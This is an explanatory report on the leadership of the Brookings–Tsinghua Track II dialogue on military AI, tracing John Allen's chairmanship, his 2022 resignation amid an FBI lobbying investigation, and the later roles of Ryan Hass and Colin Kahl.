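# Changes of leadership at Brookings and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on artificial intelligence

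## What is the Brookings–Tsinghua AI dialogue, and what was John Allen's part in it?

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a series of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on artificial intelligence (AI) in war and national security. The Brookings Institution, a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The teams first met in October 2019. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds, or plenary meetings, since then. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026). John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general and then president of Brookings, chaired the American side until he resigned in June 2022. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official,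 later headed it.

Diplomats call such talks Track II, as distinct from Track I, in which governments deal with each other directly. Two members of the American team discussed the format's value on the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast from a United Nations conference. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China center, said he had met scepticism about Track II both in government and after leaving it. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also a former official, answered that outside experts can try out ideas that governments remain free to disown. He added that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies of their own, but conceded that a Track II meeting can never claim better access than an official one.

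The term "unofficial" applies more loosely to the Chinese team. Zhu Qichao, who has run the team's work, was then deputy director of a research center at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces. The early team list in Huang (2020), *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich*, includes two engineers from China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company with a large defense business. Zhu and the engineers still took part as experts, and no participant could make commitments on a government's behalf.

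Two private bodies funded the dialogue. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names them as the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank that publishes the magazine *Noema*, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest. Both may also have helped organize the talks. Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, list them among the four organizers, and a Berggruen vice president, Nils Gilman, was a member of the project.

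### How the talks began

Three people have publicly described how the dialogue began, all at the same Brookings Institution webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, a former Brookings fellow whom Hass introduced as one of the "key drivers" behind the dialogue, started by describing the mood in 2018. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had beaten the best human players, and many people concluded that AI was improving fast enough to worry about its military uses. Talk of an arms race was common in Washington and Beijing. Meserole described the danger as a loop in which one state invests in a new weapon, a rival sees this and invests too, and the two build-ups feed each other until they produce a war that neither side wanted. Trust between the two governments was low, and they communicated very little about AI.

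Meserole also explained why the talks had only two sides. In his reading of nuclear history, the useful norms formed first between the two leading powers and then spread to other countries. Brookings hoped norms for AI would develop the same way.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, traced the dialogue to July 2019, when Tsinghua hosted its World Peace Forum, an international security conference, with a special session on AI. Xiao recalled that after the session Brookings approached Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and asked whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round followed in October. According to an account of the session published by CISS, Fu moderated it on 9 July, and the speakers included Tom Stefanick of Brookings, who later joined the American team. Stefanick told the audience that AI was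 unlikely to change most military systems in the foreseeable future. The account supports part of Xiao's recollection but does not establish who made the approach.

Forrest said instead that the dialogue began with a conversation between himself and "a very senior leader", whom the rough automated transcript does not identify. The Minderoo Foundation's *Genie in a bottle* likewise credits Forrest with "quietly facilitating" US–China conversations since 2019. These accounts can all be true, since a researcher may supply the reason for a project, a donor the money and an institution the formal request. None of the three speakers named Allen when describing how the dialogue began. He presumably approved it as president, but whether the idea was his is guesswork.

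### Chairs and project leads

Each team had a chair, the senior figure who represented it, and a project lead, who ran the work under the chair. Most confusion about who succeeded whom comes from treating the two roles as one. In its account of the sixth round, CISS (2022) called Fu and Allen the "project chairpersons" and Zhu and Hass the project leads.

The Chinese side had this arrangement from early on. Huang's report on the Munich round of February 2020 names Fu and Allen as heads of the two delegations and separately lists Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, as leader of the Chinese team. Li still held that position in December 2020. By September 2021 Zhu had taken over as project lead, with Chen Qi, the CISS secretary-general, as co-lead (CISS, 2021), while Fu remained chair.

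Hass was not Allen's successor, though he is often taken for one, because their roles overlapped by at least seven months. CISS's report on the fifth round, held on 30 October 2021, describes Hass as the US project lead and says Allen welcomed the participants as president of Brookings. Allen held that office until June 2022, according to his Brookings staff profile, *John R. Allen*.

It is less clear how much earlier Hass started. CISS's reports of the second and third rounds name Li as the Chinese team leader but don't name an American one. When the project first presented its results in public, in December 2020, the Brookings researchers on the panel were Meserole and Stefanick. In the 2026 podcast, Hass spoke of "the seven years of us doing this dialogue", which would date his involvement to 2019 if "us" includes him. It may mean only Brookings.

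### The six rounds under Allen

| Round | Date and place | Allen's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019, Beijing | Helped lead the series, by his and Fu's account |
| 2 | 14 February 2020, Munich | Led the American team |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020, online (31 October in later CISS reports) | Addressed the meeting |
| 4 | 20 April 2021, online | Later CISS summaries give only the date |
| 5 | 30 October 2021, online | Gave welcome remarks |
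| 6 | 7 April 2022, online | Gave opening remarks as US chair |

CISS gives two different dates for the third round, apparently by mistake. CISS (2020) places the meeting on 26 and 27 October, while the CISS summaries of 2021 and 2022 place it on 31 October. The earlier dates are almost certainly right, because the 2020 report on the meeting is dated 30 October.

The first three rounds followed one agenda. In Beijing the experts divided into groups to take up separate questions. They did research between meetings and exchanged the results before they met again in Munich, where some of the Chinese scholars joined by video. Meserole said that before the early rounds each team wrote memos setting out its understanding of various topics, and he thought the most useful ones covered the ways AI systems fail. If each side believes the other is rushing ahead without understanding these failures,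 each has a reason to cut corners on safety too. Reading a competent paper by the other team took away that reason.

The pandemic then moved the dialogue online, so the teams met in person only twice while Allen was chair. Meserole thought they were lucky to have met even twice, because the dinners and side conversations had given people personal relationships they could draw on later. At the third round, Allen and Fu spoke before the discussion began. The participants generally agreed that the two countries should build a mechanism for managing crises that involve AI.

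The work had become more technical by the fifth round. Hass moderated a session in which more than 20 experts compared how each country defines key terms for military AI. Zhu then took them through five hypothetical scenarios in which autonomous systems escalate a conflict. Allen thanked everyone for two years of support and said he hoped to explore paths to US–China cooperation on AI security.

The sixth round, Allen's last, drew more than 30 people and had three sessions. Zhu moderated the first, on how to define lethal autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without a human operator. In the second, the experts used short scenarios to look for rules on using such weapons and for confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that lower the risk of one side misreading the other. They concluded that the rules had to come first. Everyone accepted that any use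 of force must comply with international law, but the difficulty was how each party interprets compliance and who is responsible for a breach. Hass moderated the third session, on testing AI systems before armed forces deploy them. According to CISS's summary, Allen thanked both teams and hoped they would find practical solutions to their differences and produce something useful to decision-makers.

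In the CISS accounts, Allen opens meetings and other people run the sessions. These press notices focus on ceremony, and a chair may do much in private that they don't mention. Still, they describe Hass moderating sessions at the fifth and sixth rounds and never describe Allen doing so.

### The essays in *Noema*

The most substantial document with Allen's name on it appeared on 17 December 2020, when *Noema* published a pair of essays by the two chairs. Until then both teams had kept the talks and their findings confidential. Meserole later said that this early privacy had helped build trust.

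Allen's essay sets out the four areas that the teams had discussed:

- **Targets:** whether AI-enabled weapons need new limits on what they may attack, or whether some regions should be free of them altogether.
- **Proportionality and human oversight:** how to keep such weapons from escalating a conflict by accident.
- **Data:** what data armed forces may use to train these systems, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's training data, which could lead a machine to take civilian targets for military ones.
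- **International norms:** what part the United States and China should play in creating them.

Allen wrote that both teams affirmed that AI-enabled weapons should be used in line with international law, in particular the principles of distinction (telling military targets from civilian ones) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain). By his account, they also affirmed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the two sides should hold further dialogues on the risks.

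These commitments are modest. The law of armed conflict binds both countries whether or not their experts affirm it, "oversight or control" can cover very different practices, and the last point is a promise to keep talking. Allen also said the commitments reflected the views of the experts involved and "not necessarily their respective governments". But their value has to be judged against what else existed, and Allen complained that the two governments had no sustained dialogue on AI and national security.

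Fu's essay discussed Chinese proposals in more detail. She thought a worldwide ban on AI weapons was unachievable and the militarization of AI "all but inevitable", so she preferred to bring the weapons under existing law. The Chinese team had suggested grading them on a five-level scale from semi-automated to fully automated, which would make it easier to define what a human must do at each level. Allen's main argument was about timing. He said that most AI-enabled weapons were immature and few armed forces had deployed them widely, but that armed forces would be far less willing to accept limits once they had built such systems into their plans and doctrine. He repeated this argument the next day in a keynote speech at a Tsinghua forum, where the project presented its first results, according to CISS (2020).

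Outsiders saw Allen as the leader of the American side. Gardels described him that way in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, published in *Noema*, as did the South China Morning Post reporter Zheng in *China-US relations*. Gardels was not disinterested, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, but Zheng had no such tie.

### What a general and think-tank president added

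Allen served in the military for 38 years, according to Defense News' *Former US, NATO commander named Brookings Institution president* (2017), and commanded 150,000 American and NATO troops in Afghanistan from July 2011 to February 2013. His earlier post as principal director of Asia-Pacific policy at the Pentagon, listed in the World Economic Forum's *General John R. Allen*, may have mattered more for talks with China. He also had experience of delicate negotiation. After leaving the Marine Corps, he led a security dialogue for the Israeli–Palestinian peace process, according to The General and the Ambassador's *General John R. Allen*, and President Obama then made him envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State group. He joined Brookings in 2013 and became its eighth president in November 2017, as the Brookings Institution (2017) announced.

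Allen also knew about AI. The American Academy of Diplomacy's *John Allen* credits him as co-author, with Darrell West, of *Turning Point*, a 2020 book on policymaking and AI. While president of Brookings, he appeared with the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain at an event on future warfare, the National Defense University's *AI Will Change War*, where Husain urged American decision-makers to explore deeper uses of AI. Allen associated with people who expected armed forces to adopt AI, and in his essay he asks for limits on AI weapons but does not propose banning them.

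How Allen's position and background affected the dialogue is a matter of inference. Fu had been a vice minister, an ambassador to three countries and chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. Allen, a four-star general and the president of Brookings, was close to her in rank, which probably helped to start the talks in a setting where protocol matters. As president, he could also commit the institution's staff and reputation, which a researcher could not do. And he could discuss proportionality or human control from his experience of giving orders in a war.

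Yet Meserole and Xiao later gave other reasons why the talks had lasted. Meserole pointed to the private ground rules, the time spent together outside the sessions, and methods such as memos and war games. Xiao credited the importance of the subject, the weight of the US–China relationship, and the encouraging example of the five recognized nuclear powers, which had agreed on a joint glossary of nuclear terms. Neither mentioned the rank of the chairs. Fu praises the persistence of the discussions in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, but the short passage on the project names no participant from either country. This is only weak evidence that Allen's standing mattered little, because Meserole and Xiao were speaking at a Brookings event in January 2025, two and a half years after he had resigned during a federal lobbying investigation, and they had good reason to leave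 him out.

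## Why did Allen leave Brookings, and what happened to the dialogue in the following year?

Allen resigned as president of Brookings on 12 June 2022, five days after a news report revealed that the FBI was investigating whether he had secretly lobbied the US government for Qatar. The Justice Department closed the case in January 2023 without charging him. The allegations have no known connection with China or the dialogue. The talks continued slowly without him. After his last round in April 2022, only one more, the seventh, took place before the eighth in September 2023, where Kahl spoke.

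### The resignation

The investigation became public when an FBI agent's 77-page application for a warrant to search Allen's electronic data appeared on an open court docket, apparently because of a filing error. The Associated Press broke the story on 7 June in a report that Michigan Public ran as *FBI seizes retired general's data related to Qatar lobbying* (2022). The application disappeared from the docket the same day, after the AP asked federal authorities about it.

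Brookings put Allen on administrative leave on 8 June, and he resigned that Sunday. *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar* (Suderman and Mustian, 2022) reports that his letter gave no direct explanation. He wrote that he was leaving with a "heavy heart" and that it was "best for all concerned in this moment". A Brookings spokesperson told Clifton, a journalist at the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, that Allen had resigned so that the institution could pursue its mission "without distraction". It is not publicly known whether the board asked him to resign.

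Allen left at an awkward time for the dialogue. The sixth round had taken place only two months earlier, and CISS apparently counted it as the first of the project's third phase. The teams had agreed to publish their results but had not yet done so.

### The allegations and the outcome

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 allows Americans to lobby for a foreign government, but anyone who does so at that government's request or direction must, with some exemptions, register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship, the work and any payment. A person can count as an agent without being paid, and a wilful violation is a crime. *Court Documents and Retroactive Registration Show Continued Focus on Expansive FARA Enforcement*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, treated the Allen warrant as a sign that the department was still enforcing the act vigorously.

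The FBI's account centers on June 2017, when Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other Arab countries blockaded Qatar and President Trump appeared to side against it. Allen emailed Trump's national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, that the Qataris were "asking for some help" and wanted an American statement urging restraint on all sides. He then went to Qatar with Richard Olson, a former US ambassador. The FBI agent wrote that Allen advised the emir and other officials on how to influence American policy, and that he and Olson lobbied members of Congress after they returned.

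Before the trip, Allen also suggested a $20,000 "speaker's fee", although he was not giving a speech, followed by a longer-term arrangement. Imaad Zuberi, a political donor, paid his first-class airfare, but there is no sign that anyone paid the fee. According to the affidavit, Allen was also pursuing a multimillion-dollar deal with the Qatari government for a company on whose board he sat, and did not disclose this to the US officials he was lobbying.

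The agent also accused Allen of obstructing the investigation by giving a "false version of events" in a 2020 interview and failing to hand over relevant emails that a grand jury had demanded.

Allen denied ever working as a Qatari agent. He said he had acted to prevent a war in the Gulf that would endanger American troops. His spokesman said Allen had cooperated voluntarily with investigators and had never received a fee.

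The case ended at the end of January 2023. Allen's lawyer, David Schertler, said the Justice Department had told him that it would bring no charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act "or any other law" over the trip or the investigation that followed (Mallonee, 2023, *Justice Department closes foreign lobbying investigation into retired Marine general*). The department declined to comment, but an unnamed law enforcement official confirmed the decision to the Associated Press. The allegations are one side's account, written by an agent to persuade a judge to allow a search, and no court ever tested them. Closing the case does not show that they were false, since prosecutors may drop a case for many reasons and the department gave none.

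The alleged lobbying happened five months before Allen became president of Brookings and more than two years before the dialogue began. The alleged obstruction came later. The FBI interviewed Allen in 2020, the year of the second and third rounds, so the investigation was under way during at least part of his time as chair. It is not publicly known whether his colleagues or the Chinese team were aware of it.

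The news reports on the case discuss Qatar, its neighbors and Brookings' finances, but not the talks with Tsinghua. In April 2024, *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), an article from the Chinese hosts, credited Fu and Allen with starting the dialogue, though it called Allen, a Marine general, an admiral. Xiao Qian, the article's first author, did not mention Allen when describing the dialogue's origins at the Brookings webinar nine months later.

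### Brookings after Allen

Amy Liu, who had led Brookings's work on cities and regions, served as interim president. Cecilia Rouse, an economist who had chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, became president in January 2024.

Neither Liu nor Rouse seems to have taken over Allen's part in the dialogue. Liu was in office when the teams met for the eighth round, but the American speakers and moderators listed in CISS (2023) are Kahl, Meserole and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic. Rouse was in office by January 2025, but Kahl welcomed the audience to the Brookings Institution webinar on the talks that month. At a New York event about the dialogue, Suzanne Maloney, a vice president, gave opening remarks for Brookings, according to CISS. Allen had been president and had also led the American team, but Brookings separated the two roles after he left.

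Liu's interim term began under political pressure. On 15 July 2022 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to ask what Brookings had done to keep Allen and its other researchers from breaking the rules (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Calls for Answers from Brookings Institution About Allegations*, 2022). Brookings' reply did not satisfy her, and on 3 October she published it with a second letter asking how the institution made sure that its funding agreements with foreign governments did not undermine the independence of its research. She also doubted that Brookings could keep its leaders from illegal or inappropriate lobbying (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Seeks Answers from Brookings about Funding Agreements from Foreign Governments*, 2022).

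Most of the Qatari money predated the scandal. Clifton reported that Qatar had given Brookings tens of millions of dollars over 14 years before the relationship ended in 2021. Allen had decided in 2019 to accept no new Qatari donations, according to Suderman and Mustian. Clifton also noted that investigators had accused nobody else at Brookings of taking part in the alleged lobbying.

There is no sign that answering a senator's questions about foreign influence made Brookings nervous about its talks with Tsinghua. The relationship had never depended on Allen alone. Brookings and the university announced a joint center in Beijing in 2006, eleven years before he became president, according to *Brookings Institution* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

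### The undocumented seventh round

The seventh round took place after 7 April 2022 and before 10 August 2023. By the later date, the terminology working group that the teams founded at that round was holding its first meeting, and CISS counted seven rounds so far. The public record does not give the round's exact date, its location or the name of the American head.

CISS's interim report, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), states that by February 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with joint interpretations of 25. "February 2023" is most likely a slip for February 2024, the month of the ninth round and the date the report uses elsewhere, so the report probably does not narrow the range. If the 2023 date were right, the working group would already have existed by then, and the seventh round would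 have come earlier still. But the experts were only beginning to discuss an outline for the glossary at the August 2023 meeting, and they took up the 25 overlapping entries at their second meeting, on 19 September, according to CISS (2023).

Xiao and Zhu write that the teams kept up two dialogues a year "even during the lowest point" of relations and met in third countries when they met in person. Two a year is fair as an average, but it can't be exact for every year. The sixth round was in April 2022, the eighth in September 2023 and the ninth in February 2024, so only one of 2022 and 2023 can have had two rounds.

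The teams may have met in Munich in February 2023, but this is a guess based on their meetings there in February of 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2026, around the city's annual security conference.

The head of the American team is also hard to identify. Kahl is very unlikely, since he was a Pentagon official until July 2023 and could hardly have led an unofficial delegation before then. Allen could have led it only if the round followed the sixth within about two months, which would be the shortest gap in the series. Hass was already project lead, and Meserole closed the eighth round with Zhu Qichao, so either might have stood in, or Brookings may have found someone else.

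The round's one known result, a permanent group on terminology, grew out of work the teams had done under Allen. They had compared definitions at the fifth and sixth rounds, and at the sixth Fu had encouraged the experts to look further for common international terms. The group was a sensible next step, and the teams set it up during the period for which no American chair is on record.

By late summer 2023 the project was active again. After the August meeting, the Chinese experts met on 10 September to review the first seven rounds. On 19 September the working group made decisions about the eighth round and added international AI governance to the agenda. The full teams met in Milan on 29 September.

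### Why the rounds slowed down

The sixth and eighth rounds were nearly 18 months apart, an average of about nine months between rounds. The average gap under Allen was six months, so the rounds became about a third less frequent.

| Rounds | Dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | October 2019 to February 2020 | Just under 4 months |
| 2 to 3 | February to October 2020 | Over 8 months |
| 3 to 4 | October 2020 to April 2021 | 6 months |
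| 4 to 5 | April to October 2021 | 6 months |
| 5 to 6 | October 2021 to April 2022 | 5 months |
| 6 to 8 | April 2022 to September 2023 | Nearly 18 months over two gaps |
| 8 to 9 | September 2023 to February 2024 | Under 5 months |
| 9 to 10 | February to June 2024 | 4 months |
| 10 to 11 | June to October 2024 | Under 4 months |
| 11 to 12 | October 2024 to February 2025 | 4 months |
| 12 to 13 | February to November 2025 | 9 months |

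The rounds after Milan came in quick succession, according to the dates in CISS (2024) for the tenth, CISS (2024) for the eleventh and CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) for the twelfth. This makes the slowdown of 2022–23 look like an interruption that ended once Kahl had arrived, but the last row of the table shows that another nine months passed before the thirteenth round, which CISS (2025) places in Dubai with Kahl present. The teams had also waited eight months in 2020, when Allen was chair, so a gap of nine months can be explained without a change of leader. One of the two gaps in 2022–23 may have been much longer, but its length cannot be determined without the date of the seventh round.

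China also required arriving travellers to quarantine until 8 January 2023, so a Chinese expert who flew to a meeting in Europe faced isolation on returning home. This was a good reason to postpone a meeting in person, but the teams could still have met by video, as they had just done for four rounds in succession. The border rules could have caused the delay only if the organizers had decided to wait until they could meet in person again.

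The Taiwan crisis came less than two months after Allen resigned. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, and China responded by holding military exercises and suspending or cancelling a series of dialogues with the United States (Glaser 2022, *US-China Relations Sink Further Amid Another Taiwan Strait Crisis*). Those were official talks, and Beijing did not have to treat a think-tank meeting the same way, but this dialogue was closer to the two governments than most. Xiao and Zhu write that the organizers invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, and the Chinese project lead worked at a military university. People in such positions would be slow to meet an American team while their own government was deliberately suspending talks with Washington.

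CISS still seemed willing to meet Americans between the resignation and the crisis. *Seminar on US-China Strategic Stability* (2022), published by CISS, describes a seminar on strategic stability and crisis management that CISS ran with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization, from 29 June to 1 July 2022. More than 20 Chinese and American experts took part. Brookings was not a host, so the event is not evidence about the AI project itself, but it makes it less likely that CISS had already turned away from unofficial talks by the time Allen left.

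Relations had begun to recover by the end of 2022, but in February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the country, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing. Any meeting the teams planned in Munich that month would have come about two weeks after the shootdown.

People who took part in the dialogue blame politics. Xiao and Zhu attribute its halting progress between 2019 and 2024 to growing strategic differences and declining trust, and Xiao told the 2025 Brookings Institution webinar that geopolitical tension had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". On the Brookings Institution podcast, Edelman called the wider political relationship a main obstacle, while Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. None of them mentions the loss of a chair. But they were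 discussing progress over five to seven years, not the schedule in 2022, and an institution has little reason to publicize any trouble replacing a president who left under investigation.

The strongest circumstantial evidence that the vacancy mattered is that the eighth round took place about ten weeks after Kahl left the Pentagon in July 2023. But Chinese quarantine had ended by then and official contacts were resuming, so the timing fits the political explanation equally well. The seventh round also almost certainly went ahead with neither Allen nor Kahl leading the American team, so the vacancy alone cannot have kept the two sides from meeting.

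## What did Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl do in the dialogue after Allen?

Kahl represented the American team and Hass organized much of its work. Kahl first appeared at the eighth round, in Milan in September 2023, and still spoke for the Americans at the thirteenth, in Dubai in November 2025. It is unclear whether he headed the team in 2026. Hass, who was already project lead under Allen, stayed throughout and was still speaking publicly about the dialogue in July 2026.

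### A China specialist and a defense official

Hass worked on China in the Obama White House. R. David Edelman, a colleague there, said on the Brookings Institution podcast from Geneva that Hass had "functionally" run Xi Jinping's last state visit to the United States. Hass directs the Brookings China center and holds a chair in Taiwan studies there.

Kahl is a political scientist who has moved between universities and government. According to Brookings' *Colin Kahl*, he was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for the Middle East from 2009 to 2011, Vice President Biden's national security adviser from 2014 to 2017, and under secretary of defense for policy from April 2021 to July 2023. *Colin Kahl*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives his last day as 17 July.

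Much of Kahl's earlier work concerned civil wars, Iraq and Iran. China became central to his work at the Pentagon, where he oversaw the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which treated China as the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the department measures itself. He also led negotiations on AUKUS, the security pact with Australia and the United Kingdom. He brought recent knowledge of American defense policy to the dialogue, alongside Hass's long experience of dealing with Beijing.

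Brookings (2023) announced that Kahl had joined its foreign policy program as a scholar on 1 October 2023, two days after the Milan round, and would keep his posts at Stanford University. The announcement listed three research subjects, including the role of new technologies in deterrence, but did not mention the dialogue. Brookings had probably settled the appointment before he flew to Milan.

### Who spoke for the American side

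The table lists the Americans CISS named in its accounts of each round. The exact date of the ninth round comes from an article by Hass and Kahl.

| Round | Date and place | Americans named |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29 September 2023, Milan | Kahl gave a speech, Michael Sellitto moderated a session and Chris Meserole helped close the meeting |
| 9 | 18 February 2024, Munich | None |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024, Bali | Kahl gave a speech and helped close the meeting; Hass moderated a session; Edelman and Sellitto gave keynotes; Jackie Kerr and Jacquelyn Schneider moderated discussions |
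| 11 | 7 October 2024, Venice | Kahl gave a speech and helped close the meeting; Hass and Melanie Sisson moderated sessions |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025, Munich | None |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025, Dubai | Kahl gave remarks |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026, Munich | None |

Whenever CISS named any Americans, it included Kahl. He may well have attended the three Munich rounds too, but CISS's accounts do not confirm it. He announced the twelfth round at the Brookings Institution webinar in January 2025, saying the teams would meet the next month on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference. CISS later confirmed the place and dates. No fifteenth round had taken place by 18 August 2026, when the page presenting the report by Xiao and colleagues still listed 14 rounds.

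Kahl may not yet have headed the team in Milan. CISS described him only as a former under secretary who gave a speech there, and said that guests attended as well as team members. But at the webinar, Kahl said he had taken part as "the head of the U.S. delegation for the past couple of years". Two full years before the webinar was January 2023, when he was still at the Pentagon, so he must have been speaking loosely. He likely started no earlier than Milan, 15 months before the webinar.

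Xu (2025) also called him head of the US delegation in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a report for the state-run newspaper China Daily. Xu was covering the same webinar, so the article is not independent confirmation.

In its report on the Dubai round, CISS mistakenly called Kahl a former deputy secretary of defense, the title of the Pentagon's second-ranking official. Kahl was an under secretary, one rank lower, a post Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute describes as the department's third-highest civilian position. CISS had used the correct title in its reports on Milan, Bali and Venice.

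### How Hass and Kahl divided the work

The division of roles was clearest at the January 2025 webinar. Kahl opened with a short history of the dialogue and its main results, introduced Andrew Forrest, the project's donor, and said that Brookings was committed to independence and that the speakers' views were their own. Hass then moderated the discussion. He asked Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution, about the war games she had designed for the teams, and asked the Chinese panelists why their side seemed more skeptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task.

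The automated transcript wrongly attributes several of Hass's questions to Kahl. The panelists begin their replies by thanking "Ryan", which shows that Hass asked the questions.

Although Hass had been with the project longer, he publicly treated Kahl as the leader. He thanked Kahl for leading "our dialogue" and said, "It wouldn't happen without him." People say such things about colleagues at public events, so the remark can't establish how much Kahl did.

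Hass moderated the session on the project's next phase at the Bali round of the dialogue and the session on its follow-up plans at the Venice round. Kahl spoke at both meetings and closed each with a deputy director of CISS, Chen Qi in Bali and Xiao Qian in Venice. According to CISS, Kahl and Chen closed the Bali meeting by reviewing what the project had achieved and asking for more efficient exchanges between specialists.

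Kahl had a somewhat larger visible part than Allen, who appears in CISS's accounts mainly at the start of meetings. This may be partly because Meserole, who had closed the Milan round for the Americans while directing Brookings' work on AI, had left by January 2025 to run the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Neither Allen nor Kahl appears as moderator of a working session in these accounts. CISS does not describe who set the agenda or dealt with the Chinese team between rounds, work that could have taken far more of either man's time than the meetings did.

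Other Americans led much of the specialist work. Schneider ran a crisis simulation in Bali, Sellitto of Anthropic spoke about the industry, and Kerr moderated a session on terminology with Dong Ting of CISS. Kerr worked at the Pentagon's National Defense University, so the Americans, like the Chinese, included at least one expert from a military institution.

### Advice to two governments

Hass and Kahl published their most visible joint work on 5 April 2024, a few weeks before the first official US–China talks on AI. In the Brookings Institution article, they proposed an agenda for those talks with three main subjects:

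- **Military AI:** how to prevent unintended escalation by keeping enough human oversight of AI-enabled systems and by following international law.
- **Shared vulnerabilities:** how to reduce threats to both countries, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, or the use of AI to develop dangerous pathogens.
- **Faked media:** how to trace deepfake videos, whether to require watermarks on AI output, and which channel to use when a fake from one country starts to circulate in the other.

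Most of this advice was meant to help both governments talk, but Hass and Kahl wrote from an American perspective, and some of it was for Washington alone. They wanted the United States to work with its allies at the same time, to build support for its approach. They also wrote that the United States kept "a notable lead" over China in AI for national security.

Allen wrote his 2020 essay before there were any regular official talks on the subject, while Hass and Kahl wrote after Biden and Xi had agreed to talk. Hass and Kahl offered the dialogue's findings as a starting point and promised that the two teams would keep supporting both governments. They could put the project to more practical use than Allen could because the two leaders had agreed to talk, not because of the new head.

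Hass had already advised the governments without Kahl in January 2024, in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, which he wrote with the China technology researcher Graham Webster. They urged the governments to concentrate on a few concrete, manageable problems and warned that the talks could otherwise become a "ritual airing of grievances". Kahl's name gave the April article more weight because he had recently been a Pentagon official. It is impossible to tell which parts Hass or Kahl wrote, and their names are in alphabetical order.

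The official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, disappointed Hass. On the 2026 podcast he called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Sun Chenghao of CISS was more positive, calling the meeting "a cautious but meaningful step" in the report by Xiao and colleagues. If Hass is right, the governments had not done the preparation that both articles were meant to encourage. Neither Hass nor Sun said whether officials had used the articles.

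### Did Edelman replace Kahl?

In mid-2026 Edelman spoke about the dialogue with Xiao Qian at a United Nations conference in Geneva on AI, security and ethics. He told Hass on the podcast, published on 1 July, that the two of them were there "on behalf of Brookings". Hass called Xiao his "Chinese counterpart", and neither he nor Edelman mentioned Kahl.

Edelman was well qualified to represent the project. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), a podcast from a week earlier, he had been a special assistant to President Obama and the administration's chief cyber diplomat. He now directs a project on technology, the economy and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is a nonresident fellow in Hass's China center.

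On that earlier podcast he described a danger that he and Hass had studied at length. A plane goes down, or an air-defense system that uses some AI malfunctions, and nobody can explain what happened. Each side has less time than before to decide how to respond and to reassure the other, so an accident could turn into a war. Edelman also worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation because it seems to know better.

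By "Chinese counterpart," Hass probably meant that Edelman and Xiao were representing the two institutions on stage, not that Edelman had become head of the American team. Edelman and Xiao had also both given keynote speeches in Bali in June 2024, in a session Hass moderated on the project's future. Kahl was speaking for the American side at that round, so Edelman could appear with Xiao without having replaced him. In Geneva, Edelman credited Hass, not himself or Kahl, with having led on the issue for more than seven years.

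Kahl may have stayed on as head of the dialogue in 2026, or quietly handed it over. He last publicly described himself as its head in January 2025, and last appeared in a comparable role that November in Dubai, where he and CISS director Da Wei gave remarks. On 1 January 2026 he took on a demanding job as director of the Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford's center for international studies. Brookings described him as a scholar in residence in 2023, but his current biography there calls him a nonresident senior fellow. The biography doesn't mention the dialogue, so it isn't evidence either way.

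### How the two chairs differed

Allen was a retired general who ran the host institution. Kahl was a civilian who had just left a senior policy job and had a part-time connection to the institution. Any account of how these differences affected the talks is largely inference.

Kahl probably had better access to the American government at first, which made him a promising person for the Chinese team to talk to if it wanted its ideas to reach American officials. He had worked closely with the people running defense policy, and the Biden administration was still in office for the eighth to eleventh rounds. He also belonged to the Defense Policy Board, which gives the Pentagon outside advice, until April 2025. His Brookings biography does not say when he joined, but he must have been a member for at least part of his time leading the dialogue.

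Allen's access came more from his position. He had been out of government for several years when the talks began, but officials of either party will usually listen to the president of a major think tank. Kahl held no such position and, unlike Allen, could not commit Brookings' resources himself.

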